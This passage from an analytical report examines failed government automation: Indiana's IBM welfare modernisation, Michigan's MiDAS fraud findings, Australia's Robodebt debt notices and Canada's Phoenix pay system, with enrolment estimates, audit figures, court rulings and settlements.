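Court papers from the state's lawsuit against IBM describe individual cases, though the state had an interest in choosing the worst. One woman missed a renewal interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer, and lost her Medicaid and then her food stamps even though she had phoned to explain. A deaf applicant had to do a telephone interview, which caused a long delay. In a separate class action, reported by Courthouse News, Medicaid recipients alleged that the contractors routinely lost documents and sent requests too vague to answer. The two sets of complaints describe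 similar ways of losing benefits, but neither shows how many people lost them.

### Comparing counties

The recession that began at the end of 2007 was pushing benefit enrolment up, so Wu and Meyer compared the switched counties with counties that IBM never switched. Suppose food stamp enrolment rose by 20% in the comparison counties and by only 2% in the switched ones. The switched counties would then have 15% fewer recipients than if their enrolment had also risen by 20%.

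This method, called difference-in-differences, accounts for fixed differences between counties and for changes that affect all of them in a given month. It treats any gap that opens after a county switches as the effect of the new system. All three waves took place within seven months, so comparisons between early and late switchers make up only 8% to 11% of the estimate. Most of the rest comes from comparisons with counties that never switched.

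The state left the most populous counties until later rather than choosing at random. The counties that switched were poorer and more rural than the comparison group, from which Wu and Meyer dropped the two largest counties. The comparison is still valid if enrolment in the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, as it had for years before the switch, through recessions and booms. Unemployment also followed similar paths in both groups after the switch, and leaving out 26 counties hit by floods in 2008 made little difference to the results.

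Wu and Meyer linked state records on nearly three million recipients to federal tax data. The table gives their estimates of the enrolment gap. The numbers of people are rough calculations that apply the one-year gap to September 2007 enrolment in the switched counties. They overlap because many households used more than one programme.

| Programme | Usual time between renewals | Gap after one year | Rough number of people | Gap six years after the switch |
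|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stamps | 6 to 12 months | 15% | 37,000 | 3%, not statistically significant |
| Cash assistance | 6 months | 24% | 9,000 | None |
| Medicaid | 12 months | 4% | 15,000 | 2% |

The programmes with more frequent renewals, and so more chances for documents to go missing, lost a larger share of their recipients. To check whether this was only because poorer people relied on those programmes, Wu and Meyer looked at people who were receiving all three benefits just before the first switch. Over three years, the new system reduced this group's cash assistance enrolment by 11.5% and its food stamp enrolment by 4.2%, but hardly changed its Medicaid enrolment. Since these were the same people, the differences must come mainly from the programmes.

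Poorer counties also did worse. Those with above-median poverty rates lost a further 8.3 percentage points of food stamp enrolment over three years, and a further 14 points of cash assistance enrolment.

IBM also processed cases in the comparison counties, using the old procedures. The estimates therefore measure the effect of IBM replacing the caseworker system, and provide little evidence on whether a private firm would have done the same job worse than the state. If the comparison counties also lost experienced staff to the call centres, the true damage was larger than estimated.

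### Ineligible people or failed paperwork

A fall in enrolment does not prove that the office made mistakes, because the state had set out to remove people who did not qualify. Some economists also argue that a tedious application can be useful, because the people who need the money least are the most likely to give up. Others expect the poorest to give up first, since they have the least time and attention to spare.

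Wu and Meyer could not recheck the eligibility of each person who dropped off the rolls, so they compared how needy people were when they joined and left each programme. They judged need using tax records from 2007 or earlier, benefit amounts, education, disability and time on the programme.

The new system seems to have put off applicants who were less poor. New food stamp recipients in the counties that switched had incomes 8.9% lower than new recipients would have had under the old system, and were 6.7% more likely to be disabled.

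Among people leaving food stamps the pattern was the opposite. Compared with the people who would otherwise have left, their past incomes were 7.9% lower, they had been on the programme 9.3% longer, and they were 5.1% more likely to be disabled. People normally leave food stamps when they no longer need them or miss a deadline. During a recession, failed renewals are a much more likely explanation than rising incomes for a wave of leavers who were poorer and more often disabled.

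The system pushed some poor recipients off food stamps, but its effect in discouraging better-off newcomers was larger. The people still on food stamps were therefore slightly poorer on average than before, which looks like better targeting. An official who looked only at them would have missed the poor recipients who were pushed out.

Some evidence also suggests that the state achieved one of its aims. Federal audits of food stamp cases show that the share of overpaid cases in Indiana fell sharply after 2008 compared with the rest of the country, so some of the people who left the rolls were probably ineligible. The audit data do not separate the counties that had switched from those that had not, so the improvement may have had other causes.

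New food stamp enrolments recovered after the first two quarters and then rose slightly above normal, which Wu and Meyer attribute to people rejoining soon after they had dropped out. People who rejoined within a few months were probably eligible all along.

Other research also suggests that renewal processes can remove eligible people whose circumstances have not changed. In *Program Recertification Costs*, Homonoff and Somerville (2021) found that food stamp households given interview dates later in the month, and so less time to rebook a missed interview, were over 20% less likely to renew than households with earlier dates. Those who failed to renew because of the later date lost an average of $600 in benefits over the next year, and a quarter stayed off food stamps for more than a year. The households that dropped out were as needy as the average recipient.

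This evidence makes it likely that Indiana's new system wrongly cut off many eligible people, especially at renewal, but it does not establish how many. The tax records show that people who left the programme had been poor, but not that each of them still qualified when their benefits stopped. The 37,000 in the table therefore includes some people who should not have been receiving food stamps and some who chose not to apply.

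### The halt and the return to local offices

IBM's call backlog was visible within weeks of the first switch, but the state and IBM added 47 more counties in the spring of 2008. They halted the rollout in January 2009, before it reached Indianapolis. The phased rollout protected the 52% of the caseload that never switched, but it would have protected far more people if the state and IBM had used the first 12 counties as a test before expanding.

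Indiana asked IBM for a plan to correct the problems in March 2009, and the two agreed on one in July. In September the state instead adopted what the parties called "Plan B", a hybrid system that kept parts of the modernisation but moved eligibility decisions back to local offices and gave clients more face-to-face contact. This needed more staff and office space than the call centre model. IBM and the state could not agree on a price for it, and Indiana ended the contract in December 2009.

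Food stamp enrolment began to recover at about the time the state and IBM revised the system, but the gap in cash assistance kept growing for about two and a half years after the first switch. Wu and Meyer think the gap eventually closed largely because of turnover. Adults in Indiana can receive cash assistance for only 24 months, so most of those affected would have left within a few years anyway. The long-run figure of zero therefore does not mean that the families who lost cash assistance got it back.

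Medicaid enrolment in the switched counties was still 2% lower than in the comparison counties four years after the state abandoned IBM's system. People who had lost Medicaid may not have known they could reapply, or may not have wanted to go through the process again. The 2% estimate is less certain than the one-year estimates for the other programmes. When Wu and Meyer adjusted their tests for neighbouring counties having switched together, the Medicaid estimates were no longer statistically significant, and the food stamp result was significant only at a weaker level.

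Caseworkers had also done work that nobody had specified. IBM did not handle Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for elderly and disabled people on low incomes, but participation in it fell by 2% to 3% in the switched counties. Wu and Meyer suggest this was because caseworkers used to tell people about other programmes. Participation in Social Security pensions and Medicare, which most recipients get regardless of income, barely changed.

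### Who paid

Indiana and IBM sued each other on the same day. The state wanted more than $170m in damages and IBM wanted nearly $100m. In 2012 the trial judge, David Dreyer, sided mostly with IBM and awarded it $52m before interest. Law360 (2012) reported that Dreyer blamed both sides and called Indiana's taxpayers the "apparent losers".

IBM argued that the state's design had been doomed from the start. It also pointed to the recession, the floods of 2008 and a surge of applications to a new state health plan. These added to the workload, but comparison counties faced the same recession without the same fall in enrolment, and the first counties to switch were already losing food stamp recipients in the winter of 2007-08. The higher courts did not accept the excuse either. Indiana's Supreme Court held in 2016 that the contract had given IBM ways to deal with such pressures, and that its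 repeated failure to meet timeliness standards was a material breach, serious enough to justify ending the contract.

A new trial judge then set the state's damages at $128m. The state owed IBM $49.5m for equipment and for taking over its subcontracts, along with some smaller fees, so IBM had to pay the difference of $78.2m. The Indiana Supreme Court upheld the award in *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana* (2019) and held that the state owed IBM interest on its share from the second trial judgment in August 2017. On rehearing in October 2019, the court moved the starting date to March 2018, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services (2019). By then the state had waited almost ten years for the money, which was less than a fifth of the $437m it had paid IBM.

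Of the damages, $125m covered the state's extra costs of moving to the hybrid system. One judge, Geoffrey Slaughter, dissented on this point, arguing that Indiana had bought a call centre system and was now charging IBM for the additional staff, space and services of a better one. The other judges accepted that the two systems were essentially the same for the purposes of the contract. Either way, a system with enough local staff cost more than the call centre system Indiana had planned to save money with.

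The people who lost benefits were not parties to this case. The $125m in damages compensated the state for its own spending, and none of it was for missed food stamps or medical bills. Because the federal government paid for food stamps, wrongly closing a case cost Indiana very little directly. The state and IBM therefore had much more reason to track the cost of running the system than to count what families lost.

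Indiana still has that incentive. Its food stamp payment error rate rose last year and could cost the state more than $140m a year from 2027, according to Inside INdiana Business' *Indiana SNAP payment error rate rises* (2026). Auditors calculate the rate from a sample of active cases, so overpaying a family raises it, but wrongly cutting the family off does not. To avoid the bill, the state could hire more staff to check claims properly or refuse more people whose paperwork is incomplete.

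## Automated debt notices in Michigan and Australia

Michigan and Australia used computers to demand that people repay benefits, sometimes years after receiving them. In both places, the government treated a mismatch between two sets of records as a debt unless the recipient disproved it. Michigan's unemployment system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), went live in October 2013 and made fraud findings without human review until August 2015. The Australian scheme, known as Robodebt, raised debts against welfare recipients between July 2015 and November 2019.

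### Why Michigan automated its fraud findings

In 2010 Michigan owed the federal government almost $4bn because of the cost of unemployment benefits during the recession. The state's request for bids for a new computer system made lower operating costs the top priority, according to Bridge Michigan. Auditors had told the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency that its staff were too hesitant to accuse claimants of fraud. The auditors thought this might have cost $158m to $278m in overpayments over three years.

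The agency hired a consultancy, CSG Government Solutions, whose advice appears in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by claimants. CSG wanted to end the staff's reluctance, partly by offering claimants fewer questionnaire answers that would clear them of fraud. But it also advised that the software should only recommend a decision for an examiner to review. The agency instead let the software make the decisions. A software company, FAST Enterprises, built the system using rules the agency wrote.

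### From a wage mismatch to a fraud finding

MiDAS looked for discrepancies between the wages employers had paid and the benefits people had claimed. When it found one, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they had chosen electronic messages and 14 if they used the post. If they missed the deadline, MiDAS recorded a finding that they had knowingly misled the agency to obtain benefits.

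Some multiple-choice answers led to a fraud finding even if the claimant also said the mistake was unintentional. One of them was "I needed the money", according to Bridge Michigan. Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS could not assess. The agency had also dropped the warning on its older form that failing to reply would result in a fraud finding.

Some of the discrepancies came from the way the agency calculated weekly wages. Employers reported wages by the quarter, while claimants qualified for benefits week by week. The agency often spread a quarter's wages evenly over 13 weeks, a method called income averaging. Someone who earned $5,200 in the first eight weeks, then lost their job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned $400 in each of the last five weeks. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

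Missing records caused other false accusations. A 2017 Detroit Free Press investigation, republished by Government Technology as *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, found that the agency lost or corrupted some data when it moved records from its 30-year-old mainframe. MiDAS also could not read forms that claimants had faxed or mailed and staff had scanned into a separate system. In one case, the agency's representative confirmed at a hearing that a landscaping worker had truthfully reported quitting his job. The judge threw out the fraud finding in April 2014, 16 months before the agency stopped the automated decisions.

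### Notices and penalties

After a fraud finding, MiDAS issued two notices with the same title and form number. One explained why the agency thought it had overpaid, and the other stated that the claimant had misled the agency. Neither explained why the agency thought the error was deliberate. The claimant had 30 days to appeal, and the notices did not mention that the agency could accept late appeals for good cause. MiDAS then demanded payment and intercepted tax refunds. If that did not cover the debt, the agency took money from the claimant's wages.

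MiDAS reopened cases from as far back as 2007, so many of the people it accused had long ago stopped checking for messages from the agency. Patti Jo Cahoo, for whom the lawsuit is named, stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014 and found her guilty of fraud a year later because she had not replied. It charged her $7,095 for the benefits and a penalty of $28,380. Cahoo admitted that she had deleted some of the agency's emails.

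Michigan's unemployment agency sent Kristen Mendyk's notices to an address where she no longer lived. Between 2014 and 2016 it took $5,984 from her tax refunds and wages, while the post office returned several of its letters as undeliverable. She conceded that she had reported her wages wrongly, but said it was a mistake. The state auditor found in April 2016 that the agency kept writing to addresses after its letters had come back, according to a claimants' lawyer in InsuranceNewsNet's *Ruling awaited on class-action suit against UI Agency*. In Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess*, Steve Gray, a law professor who ran a project advising claimants, said some people first learned they had been accused when they lost part of their pay.

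State law set the penalty at up to four times the overpayment, the highest rate in the country. A person who wrongly received $1,000 could owe $5,000 plus interest. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the agency could not lower the rate by itself. New laws in 2017 reduced the penalty and delayed the start of interest charges.

### How many staff Michigan laid off

Press accounts often link MiDAS to mass layoffs but differ on the number. *Michigan To Cut Staff At Unemployment Offices* (Associated Press, 2012) put it at 432 people, 255 permanent and 177 temporary. Bridge Michigan later put it at more than 500. *FY 2013-14* (Holland, 2013), a state budget summary by the legislature's fiscal analysts, lists a cut of $37.2m and 402 of 1,262.7 full-time equivalent posts, or about a third. The 402 may be lower than the press count because many of the temporary workers were part-time.

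The layoffs happened in August and October 2012, a year before MiDAS went live. Holland attributes them to smaller federal grants, which are based on a state's insured unemployment rate. Claims had fallen steeply as the car industry recovered, and about half the states faced similar funding cuts, according to CNNMoney's *Michigan to lay off 400 unemployment workers* (2012). State officials said that technology and online services would streamline the work, but the evidence does not show that MiDAS replaced the 402 posts, or that the state cut them because it expected savings from MiDAS.

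Even so, the agency was short of staff. In August 2012 it answered fewer than 10% of more than a million calls (Wyant, 2012, *Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency set to layoff 432 employees*). A second round of layoffs later left about 100 people answering phones.

### What the 93% figure covers

The best-known figure about MiDAS, its 93% error rate, comes from a state review of 22,427 cases in which the computer alone had made the fraud finding. Reviewers overturned 20,965 of these and upheld 1,462, the Associated Press reported in January 2017. The 93% rate does not cover the other fraud findings of the period or the far larger number of ordinary benefit claims that MiDAS handled.

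The state then reviewed every fraud finding from October 2013 to August 2015 that the claimant had not appealed. The results are in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Cases reviewed | Number | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review, computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Full review, computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
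| Full review, computer then investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The full review implies about 44,000 wrong fraud findings, or 70% of the total. Some people had more than one case, so this is not a count of people.

A reversed finding means only that the agency had not shown fraud, and the person may still have been overpaid. The Talent Investment Agency, which oversaw the unemployment agency, maintained that in most of the reversed cases people had been overpaid but had not intended to deceive anyone. Under the correct rule, many of them would still have owed the overpayment, but not a penalty of up to four times that amount.

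Faulty calculations mattered more in the cases that staff had handled. Halfway through that part of the review, averaged wages accounted for 72% of the reversals, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In these cases, the agency had no weekly records showing that the claimant had been overpaid.

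A state audit in February 2016 found that judges hearing appeals upheld only 8% of fraud findings, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this figure alone could have overstated the problem, but the later reviews suggest it did not do so by much.

### The penalty fund

Claimants' penalties went into an account that also received penalties and interest from employers who paid their unemployment taxes late. The balance rose from $3.1m in September 2011 to $154.7m in September 2016, according to the House Fiscal Agency's *Contingent Fund Penalty and Interest Transfer to General Fund* (2016).

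MiDAS does not explain all of this growth. *Contingent Fund, Penalty and Interest Account* (Gielczyk, 2019) shows that the balance had already reached $35.1m on 30 September 2013, the day before MiDAS went live. The state had also nearly stopped spending from the account. But annual revenue more than doubled over the next three years, from $26.7m to $61m. Gielczyk, a legislative analyst, writes that nobody knows how much of the increase came from people the agency had wrongly accused.

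In 2015 the legislature allowed the state to spend money from the account on job training as well as on running the unemployment agency, and the next budget took $15.6m for a skilled trades programme. The legislature later moved $10m into the state's general fund. By 2017-18 some of the penalty money was replacing general taxes that had paid for training. Because the penalties now helped pay for other services, the state had a reason to keep collecting them.

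### Income averaging in Australia

Robodebt used the same arithmetic over a longer period. Centrelink, the agency that pays Australian welfare benefits, based them on a person's earnings in each fortnight, while the tax office held a total for the year. If the annual total was higher than the recipient had reported, and the recipient did not supply fortnightly details, Robodebt divided the total by 26 and recalculated the benefit.

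In a simplified example, a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 in that fortnight. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims the benefit for the second half. While claiming, she correctly reports no earnings.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
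| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | Not claimed | A$50 |

The system calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of the last 13 fortnights, so she owes A$5,850. The department often added a 10% recovery fee, which brings the demand to A$6,435. She actually owes nothing. Averaging would have given the right answer if she had earned the same amount every fortnight, so the false debts fell mainly on people with irregular work, such as casual workers, students and people who had recently lost a job.

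Deanna Amato, a Melbourne woman, received a demand for about A$2,750 and challenged the debt in the Federal Court with help from Victoria Legal Aid. When the department later recalculated the debt from her actual pay records, it came to A$1.48.

### How the checks passed to recipients

Before Robodebt, a compliance officer who saw a mismatch usually asked the recipient about it and could require the employer to hand over pay records. This was slow, and officers carried out about 20,000 reviews a year. From 2016 the department wrote to recipients asking them to confirm or correct the tax office figure online. If they did not respond, or could not find payslips from as long ago as 2010-11, the system averaged their earnings.

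With recipients doing the checking, the department expected to carry out about 783,000 reviews in 2016-17, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints against federal agencies. That is nearly 40 times as many as before. If an officer had spent three hours on each, the work would have needed about 1,470 full-time staff. A count of reviews per officer would show a huge rise in productivity, but it would leave out the time recipients spent finding old payslips and contacting former employers, who had no obligation to hurry.

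Some people never saw the request because the department had sent it to old addresses. Its early letters also left out the phone number of the team that could help, so recipients who could not use the website had trouble finding anyone to explain the debt.

### Recoveries written into the budget

In its May 2015 budget, the Australian government counted on A$1.7bn over five years from a package of welfare compliance measures built largely on these income checks. It booked this saving before testing how many of the mismatches were real debts, although it expected the money to come from recipients rather than staff cuts. Later measures raised the expected total to about A$4.7bn.

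Once the money was in the budget, any minister who ended averaging would have had to find it elsewhere. Officials had a similar problem because reviews in which an officer obtained real payslips cost more and were less likely to produce a debt. Michigan's legislature did not depend on a target in the same way because it spent most of its penalty money after it had arrived.

The Robodebt scheme was forecast to save money, but the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, estimated that it had cost the Australian government about A$565m more than it saved, including the cost of running and undoing it.

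### What the Royal Commission found

Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the inquiry and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The law based benefits on what people had earned in each fortnight, and an average is not evidence of that. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned about this in late 2014, before the budget measure went to ministers, but the proposal that reached the cabinet did not disclose it. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejects.

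The department had later chances to stop. Staff who handled the reviews complained to managers that the debts were wrong. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that an averaged income could not prove a debt. An appeal would have put the question to a higher court, but the department did not appeal and kept sending out debts based on averaged income. It did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, shortly before it conceded Amato's case.

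The commission also heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. It did not try to put a number on such deaths.

### The settlements

The Australian government announced in May 2020 that it would refund averaged debts. When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in June 2021, it found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76bn from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751m of it. The settlement added A$112m in compensation, or about A$260 per person before legal costs. After the commission published evidence that officials had known of the legal problem, the claimants' lawyers reopened the case. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475m, subject to the court's approval.

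Compensation in Michigan reached far fewer people. In January 2017 the state settled a federal lawsuit, agreeing to stop collecting on the automated findings and to review them. By August it was refunding $20.8m to people it had cleared. A separate class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, sought damages for harm that refunds did not cover, such as lost homes and bankruptcies.

The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that only people from whom the state first collected money on or after 9 March 2015 could join that class, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022). This excluded people who had lost money in the first 17 months of MiDAS. In July 2022 the court allowed the remaining claimants to seek damages, and three months later the state agreed to pay $20m. A judge approved the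 settlement, which covered about 3,000 people, in January 2024, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. The payment averages about $6,700 each before legal fees.

In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit ruled in 2023 that two of the agency's supervisors were immune from Cahoo's claim, because no earlier case had made clear that forms like Michigan's were unlawful. The judges noted that the agency had sent all four remaining plaintiffs questionnaires and notices before it took any money. The court did not decide whether the forms violated the Constitution.

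### Bad rules and too few staff

More staff would not have prevented much of this harm, because staff who followed the same rules made the same mistakes. In Michigan, investigators handled 22,589 of the reviewed cases, and the state still reversed 44% of their fraud findings. Like the computer, they followed rules that counted a missed deadline as fraud. The state reversed 85% of the computer's findings, which suggests that human attention helped, though the agency may also have sent investigators different kinds of cases.

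Similarly, in the first year of Australia's scheme, before the online system, officers themselves sent out debts based on averaged income, and those debts were unlawful too. Better letters and more phone help after 2017 made it easier to contest a debt, but the department kept using averages for two more years.

Other harm did come from a shortage of people to notice and correct errors. Michigan's backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, so people who challenged a finding could wait a long time for a judge. In May 2014 the agency had two people working on the wage cases transferred from the old computer, and those cases were often missing documents. Somebody could have followed up on the warnings in returned letters and judges' rulings.

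Checking the computer's findings would not have taken many staff. MiDAS made about 40,000 findings on its own in 22 months, or roughly 1,800 a month. Checking them would have taken about 13 full-time examiners at an hour per finding, or about 52 at half a day per finding. The state had cut 402 posts. At the average cost of those posts, 52 examiners would have cost about $4.8m a year. The state later paid over $40m in refunds and the *Bauserman* settlement. However, the examiners would have needed the authority to reject a bad finding, and even CSG's plan required a manager's approval whenever an examiner disagreed with the software.

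Michigan later passed a law ending automated fraud findings, but during the pandemic its staff could not keep up with reviews. MiDAS flagged 540,000 of 1.7 million claims for possible fraud in 2020, Bridge Michigan reported. Flags no longer led straight to penalties, but the agency froze payments until staff could review the case. Some flags were justified, as criminals were filing claims in other people's names. The agency settled 20% of eligibility disputes within three weeks, compared with an average of 74% over the previous five years.

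Felicia Christian, a teaching assistant, received $2,500 in benefits in 2014 before the agency accused her of fraud and demanded nearly $100,000. Judges cleared her in 2018 and 2019. When she lost her next job in the pandemic, the agency began taking almost $300 from her benefits every two weeks to repay the old debt.

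## Canada's pay system and the staff cut before it worked

Canada's federal government cut staff because of new software, whereas the evidence does not firmly link Michigan's layoffs to its new computer system. Canada eliminated about 1,200 pay-processing jobs, expecting a system called Phoenix to let 460 people do the same work. Phoenix went live in February 2016. By June 2017 more than 150,000 public servants were waiting for someone to process a change to their pay.

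### The business case

In 2009 the government's pay system was about 40 years old. Turnover was above average among its pay advisors, the specialists who enter pay changes, answer employees' questions and correct errors. The government decided to replace the software for all 290,000 employees. For 46 of its 101 departments and agencies, it would also move the advisors' work to a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, where 460 advisors and 90 support staff would replace those departments' 1,200 advisors. The other 55 would keep their own advisors, about 800 in total.

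The programme had a budget of C$310m and was meant to save about C$70m a year from 2016-17, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018). Most of the saving depended on each pay advisor handling more employees' files. Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department in charge, expected the average to rise from 184 files to 200 once the advisors worked in one place, and then to 400 with Phoenix.

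At 400 files each, 460 advisors could handle 184,000 files, exactly the number of employees in the 46 departments, so the plan left no spare capacity if the software did less than promised. The starting figure of 184 files per advisor may also have been too high, because 184,000 files shared among 1,200 posts is about 153 each, though vacant posts could explain the difference.

*Lessons Learned from the Transformation of Pay Administration Initiative* (2018), a study the government commissioned from the consulting firm Goss Gilroy, puts the expected saving slightly higher, at C$78.1m a year. Only C$10.8m of this was to come from bringing the advisors together. The largest part, C$35.3m, depended on linking the pay software to personnel records. Another C$17.6m depended on employees and managers entering their own data, and C$14.4m on automatic calculations and other changes to the work. About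 86% of the saving therefore required Phoenix to work and people to know how to use it.

The government budgeted for the full savings from Phoenix in the system's first year, before any had been achieved. Goss Gilroy argues that the government should realistically have expected costs to rise that year, because departments needed to keep some advisors while everyone learned the system.

### Functions dropped to stay within the budget

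In spring 2012 IBM, the contractor, estimated that Phoenix would cost C$274m to build and install. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that controls spending, had approved C$155m three years earlier. The executives running the project worked with IBM to shrink the system until it fitted the budget, and the department did not consider asking for more money.

They removed or postponed more than 100 pay functions, planning to add the important ones after all 101 departments had switched. These included processing retroactive pay, which is pay for a period that has already passed, and automatically calculating some acting pay, the extra money an employee earns while temporarily covering for a superior. Leaving out retroactive processing was serious because more than half of the government's pay transactions dated back at least 60 days, according to Goss Gilroy.

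Advisors had to do by hand whatever the software could not, so each function the executives dropped added to the advisors' work. Meanwhile, the government was still cutting advisors based on the original design. The executives did not revise the expected savings or hire more advisors. They also saved money by testing less, assigning fewer people to help departments prepare, and cutting the gap between the two launch dates from seven months to two.

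### Moving the work to Miramichi

The department moved the work to Miramichi in stages from May 2012, while the old software was still running. Many existing advisors did not move there, so much of the centre's staff was new to the job.

In October 2014, 16 months before the pay system launched, the government told more than 700 advisors that it would cut their jobs. Many looked for other work and left early, and the government ran short of advisors. Their backlog went to Miramichi. Dutch tax staff also left early, before automation was ready.

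By July 2015 the department knew that the centre's advisors could handle only about 150 files each, or 69,000 in total, but it had already given the centre 92,000. The auditors attributed the shortfall largely to a lack of training and experience. The executives still expected each advisor's output to more than double under Phoenix, and the centre was due to take on the other 92,000 files.

### The cancelled pilot and the launch

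The project team had planned to pilot Phoenix in one department, Natural Resources Canada, before the rest of the government switched. In June 2015 the executives cancelled the pilot because the software had major defects and rescheduling the pilot would have delayed the launch, even though the defects were themselves a good reason to delay it.

The auditors later examined 111 of the 984 functions that advisors were supposed to have when Phoenix started. Thirty were missing, and 20% of the other 81 had failed their tests. The department had not retested those functions, nor had it tested the system as a whole.

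Fourteen departments and agencies, including some of the largest, raised serious concerns in January 2016 about the training, the testing and the Miramichi centre. The consultancy Gartner advised starting with a few departments that had simple pay, and running the old and new systems side by side. The executives did not consider this advice before the launch.

At a meeting that month, officials gave more than 30 senior civil servants their reasons for not delaying the launch. One was that the government lacked the money and the pay advisors to keep the old system going. It had already let advisors go because Phoenix was coming.

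The Phoenix pay system went live in 34 departments in February 2016 and in the other 67 in April. Nobody had prepared a workable way to return to the old system, according to *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay*, Public Services and Procurement Canada's recent account of what it has learned.

### The backlog and the errors

Advisors receive a pay request whenever someone's pay or details need to change, for example because of parental leave, overtime or an earlier mistake. The table, with figures from the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017), shows the number of outstanding requests in the departments that used the Miramichi centre.

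| Date | Stage | Outstanding requests | Employees waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Hiring at Miramichi complete | 41,774 | 15,480 |
| January 2016 | Last month before the launch | 95,589 | 35,912 |
| April 2016 | All departments on Phoenix | 206,223 | 72,182 |
| June 2017 | 16 months after the launch | 494,534 | 152,517 |

The department's own count was lower because it left out requests that it thought might be duplicates or had no financial effect. The auditors included them, since an advisor had to open each one to find out. Under the government's terms of employment, most changes should reach an employee's pay within about 30 days. In June 2017 employees were waiting more than three months on average, and about 49,000 had waited over a year.

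The auditors also checked the pay of a sample of employees from across the government. In April 2016, 30% had an error in their pay, and a year later 51% did. Over the year, 62% were paid wrongly at least once.

By June 2017 the government owed C$228m to 51,000 people it had underpaid, or about C$4,500 each. It had overpaid another 59,000 people by C$295m, or about C$5,000 each, which they would have to repay. These unresolved errors totalled more than C$520m.

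Employees whose pay changed frequently were the most exposed to problems. Those who took parental leave, were promoted or moved between departments needed an advisor to process the change, and some who moved received pay from both departments. About one in four outstanding requests concerned acting pay. Phoenix also could not automatically apply the complex pay rules for prison officers, Coast Guard crews, nurses and other shift workers, who made up almost 10% of federal staff.

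Phoenix needed the details of new employees, such as summer students, on the day they started, but departments sent the details eight to ten days later on average. Before the launch, departments had tested only some types of pay, and usually not complicated ones such as pay for seasonal and part-time work. Statistics Canada avoided the problem by keeping its existing pay system for temporary census staff.

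In early 2017 the department gave priority to parental and disability leave, and by June it was meeting its target for both. But it counted the wait only from when a request reached Miramichi, so most employees waited longer than the official figure.

### How much the staff cut explains

The backlog more than doubled in the year before Phoenix launched, so the software did not cause that increase. Some of the increase was old work, because departments were still transferring their files to Miramichi along with their unfinished requests. In June and September 2015, the centre processed more requests than it received. Even so, the auditors concluded that centralisation was already increasing the backlog, and advisors were complaining of excessive workloads.

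From January 2016 to June 2017 the backlog grew by about 23,000 requests a month, compared with about 4,500 a month in 2015. The centre now had twice as many files, and Phoenix made them harder to process. Entering certain data while the system was calculating pay caused errors, so the department locked advisors out of parts of the system for about five of every ten working days. Phoenix also rejected requests, often without the advisors knowing why. The department added the missing function for retroactive acting pay in March 2017, but 40% of acting pay requests still needed some manual work.

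The pay centre would have struggled with so few staff even if the software had been good. At 150 files per advisor, serving 184,000 employees required about 1,230 advisors, almost the same as the number of posts the government had eliminated. If Phoenix had only matched the old system, the centre would have been about 770 people short.

When HMRC rehired helpline staff in 2015, waiting times fell within months. Canada's pay department had added about 570 people by mid-2017, but open cases did not peak until January 2018. The delay suggests that a shortage of staff was only part of the problem, although new advisors also took time to train.

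The 55 departments that kept their advisors used the same software without the same staff cut, so they could have been a useful comparison. However, the auditors had no backlog figures for them. The auditors did examine two of these departments, and both had trouble getting accurate information into Phoenix on time.

Officials now tend to blame the way the government organised the work. The department's *Health Check on the Human Resources and Pay Feasibility Project* (2026) cites independent reviews and attributes the problems to business processes rather than technology. Arianne Reza, the civil servant who heads the department, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts in May 2026 that the government had underestimated the difficulty of changing the software and centralising the staff at the same time (*Evidence*, 2026).

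This explanation is partly right, as the late paperwork for new employees shows. But the executives launched Phoenix knowing that it lacked critical functions. Experienced advisors could have done much of the missing work by hand, but the government had just let many of them go.

### The saving that became a cost

By mid-2017 the government had hired, planned to hire or reassigned close to 1,400 people to deal with the pay problems, more than the 1,200 posts it had eliminated. It also suspended its plan to cut departments' budgets by C$70m a year. The repairs were expected to cost C$540m over three years. The money from the suspended cuts would cover C$210m of this, leaving C$330m to find elsewhere. The auditors thought the final bill would be much higher.

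The Parliamentary Budget Officer (2019), who analyses public finances for Canada's Parliament, reported that the old system cost C$681 per employee account to run in 2009-10 and Phoenix cost C$1,073 in 2017-18. Inflation explains some of the rise, because the figures are not adjusted for it. The 2009-10 figure comes from the business case for replacing the old system, so it is unlikely to be too low.

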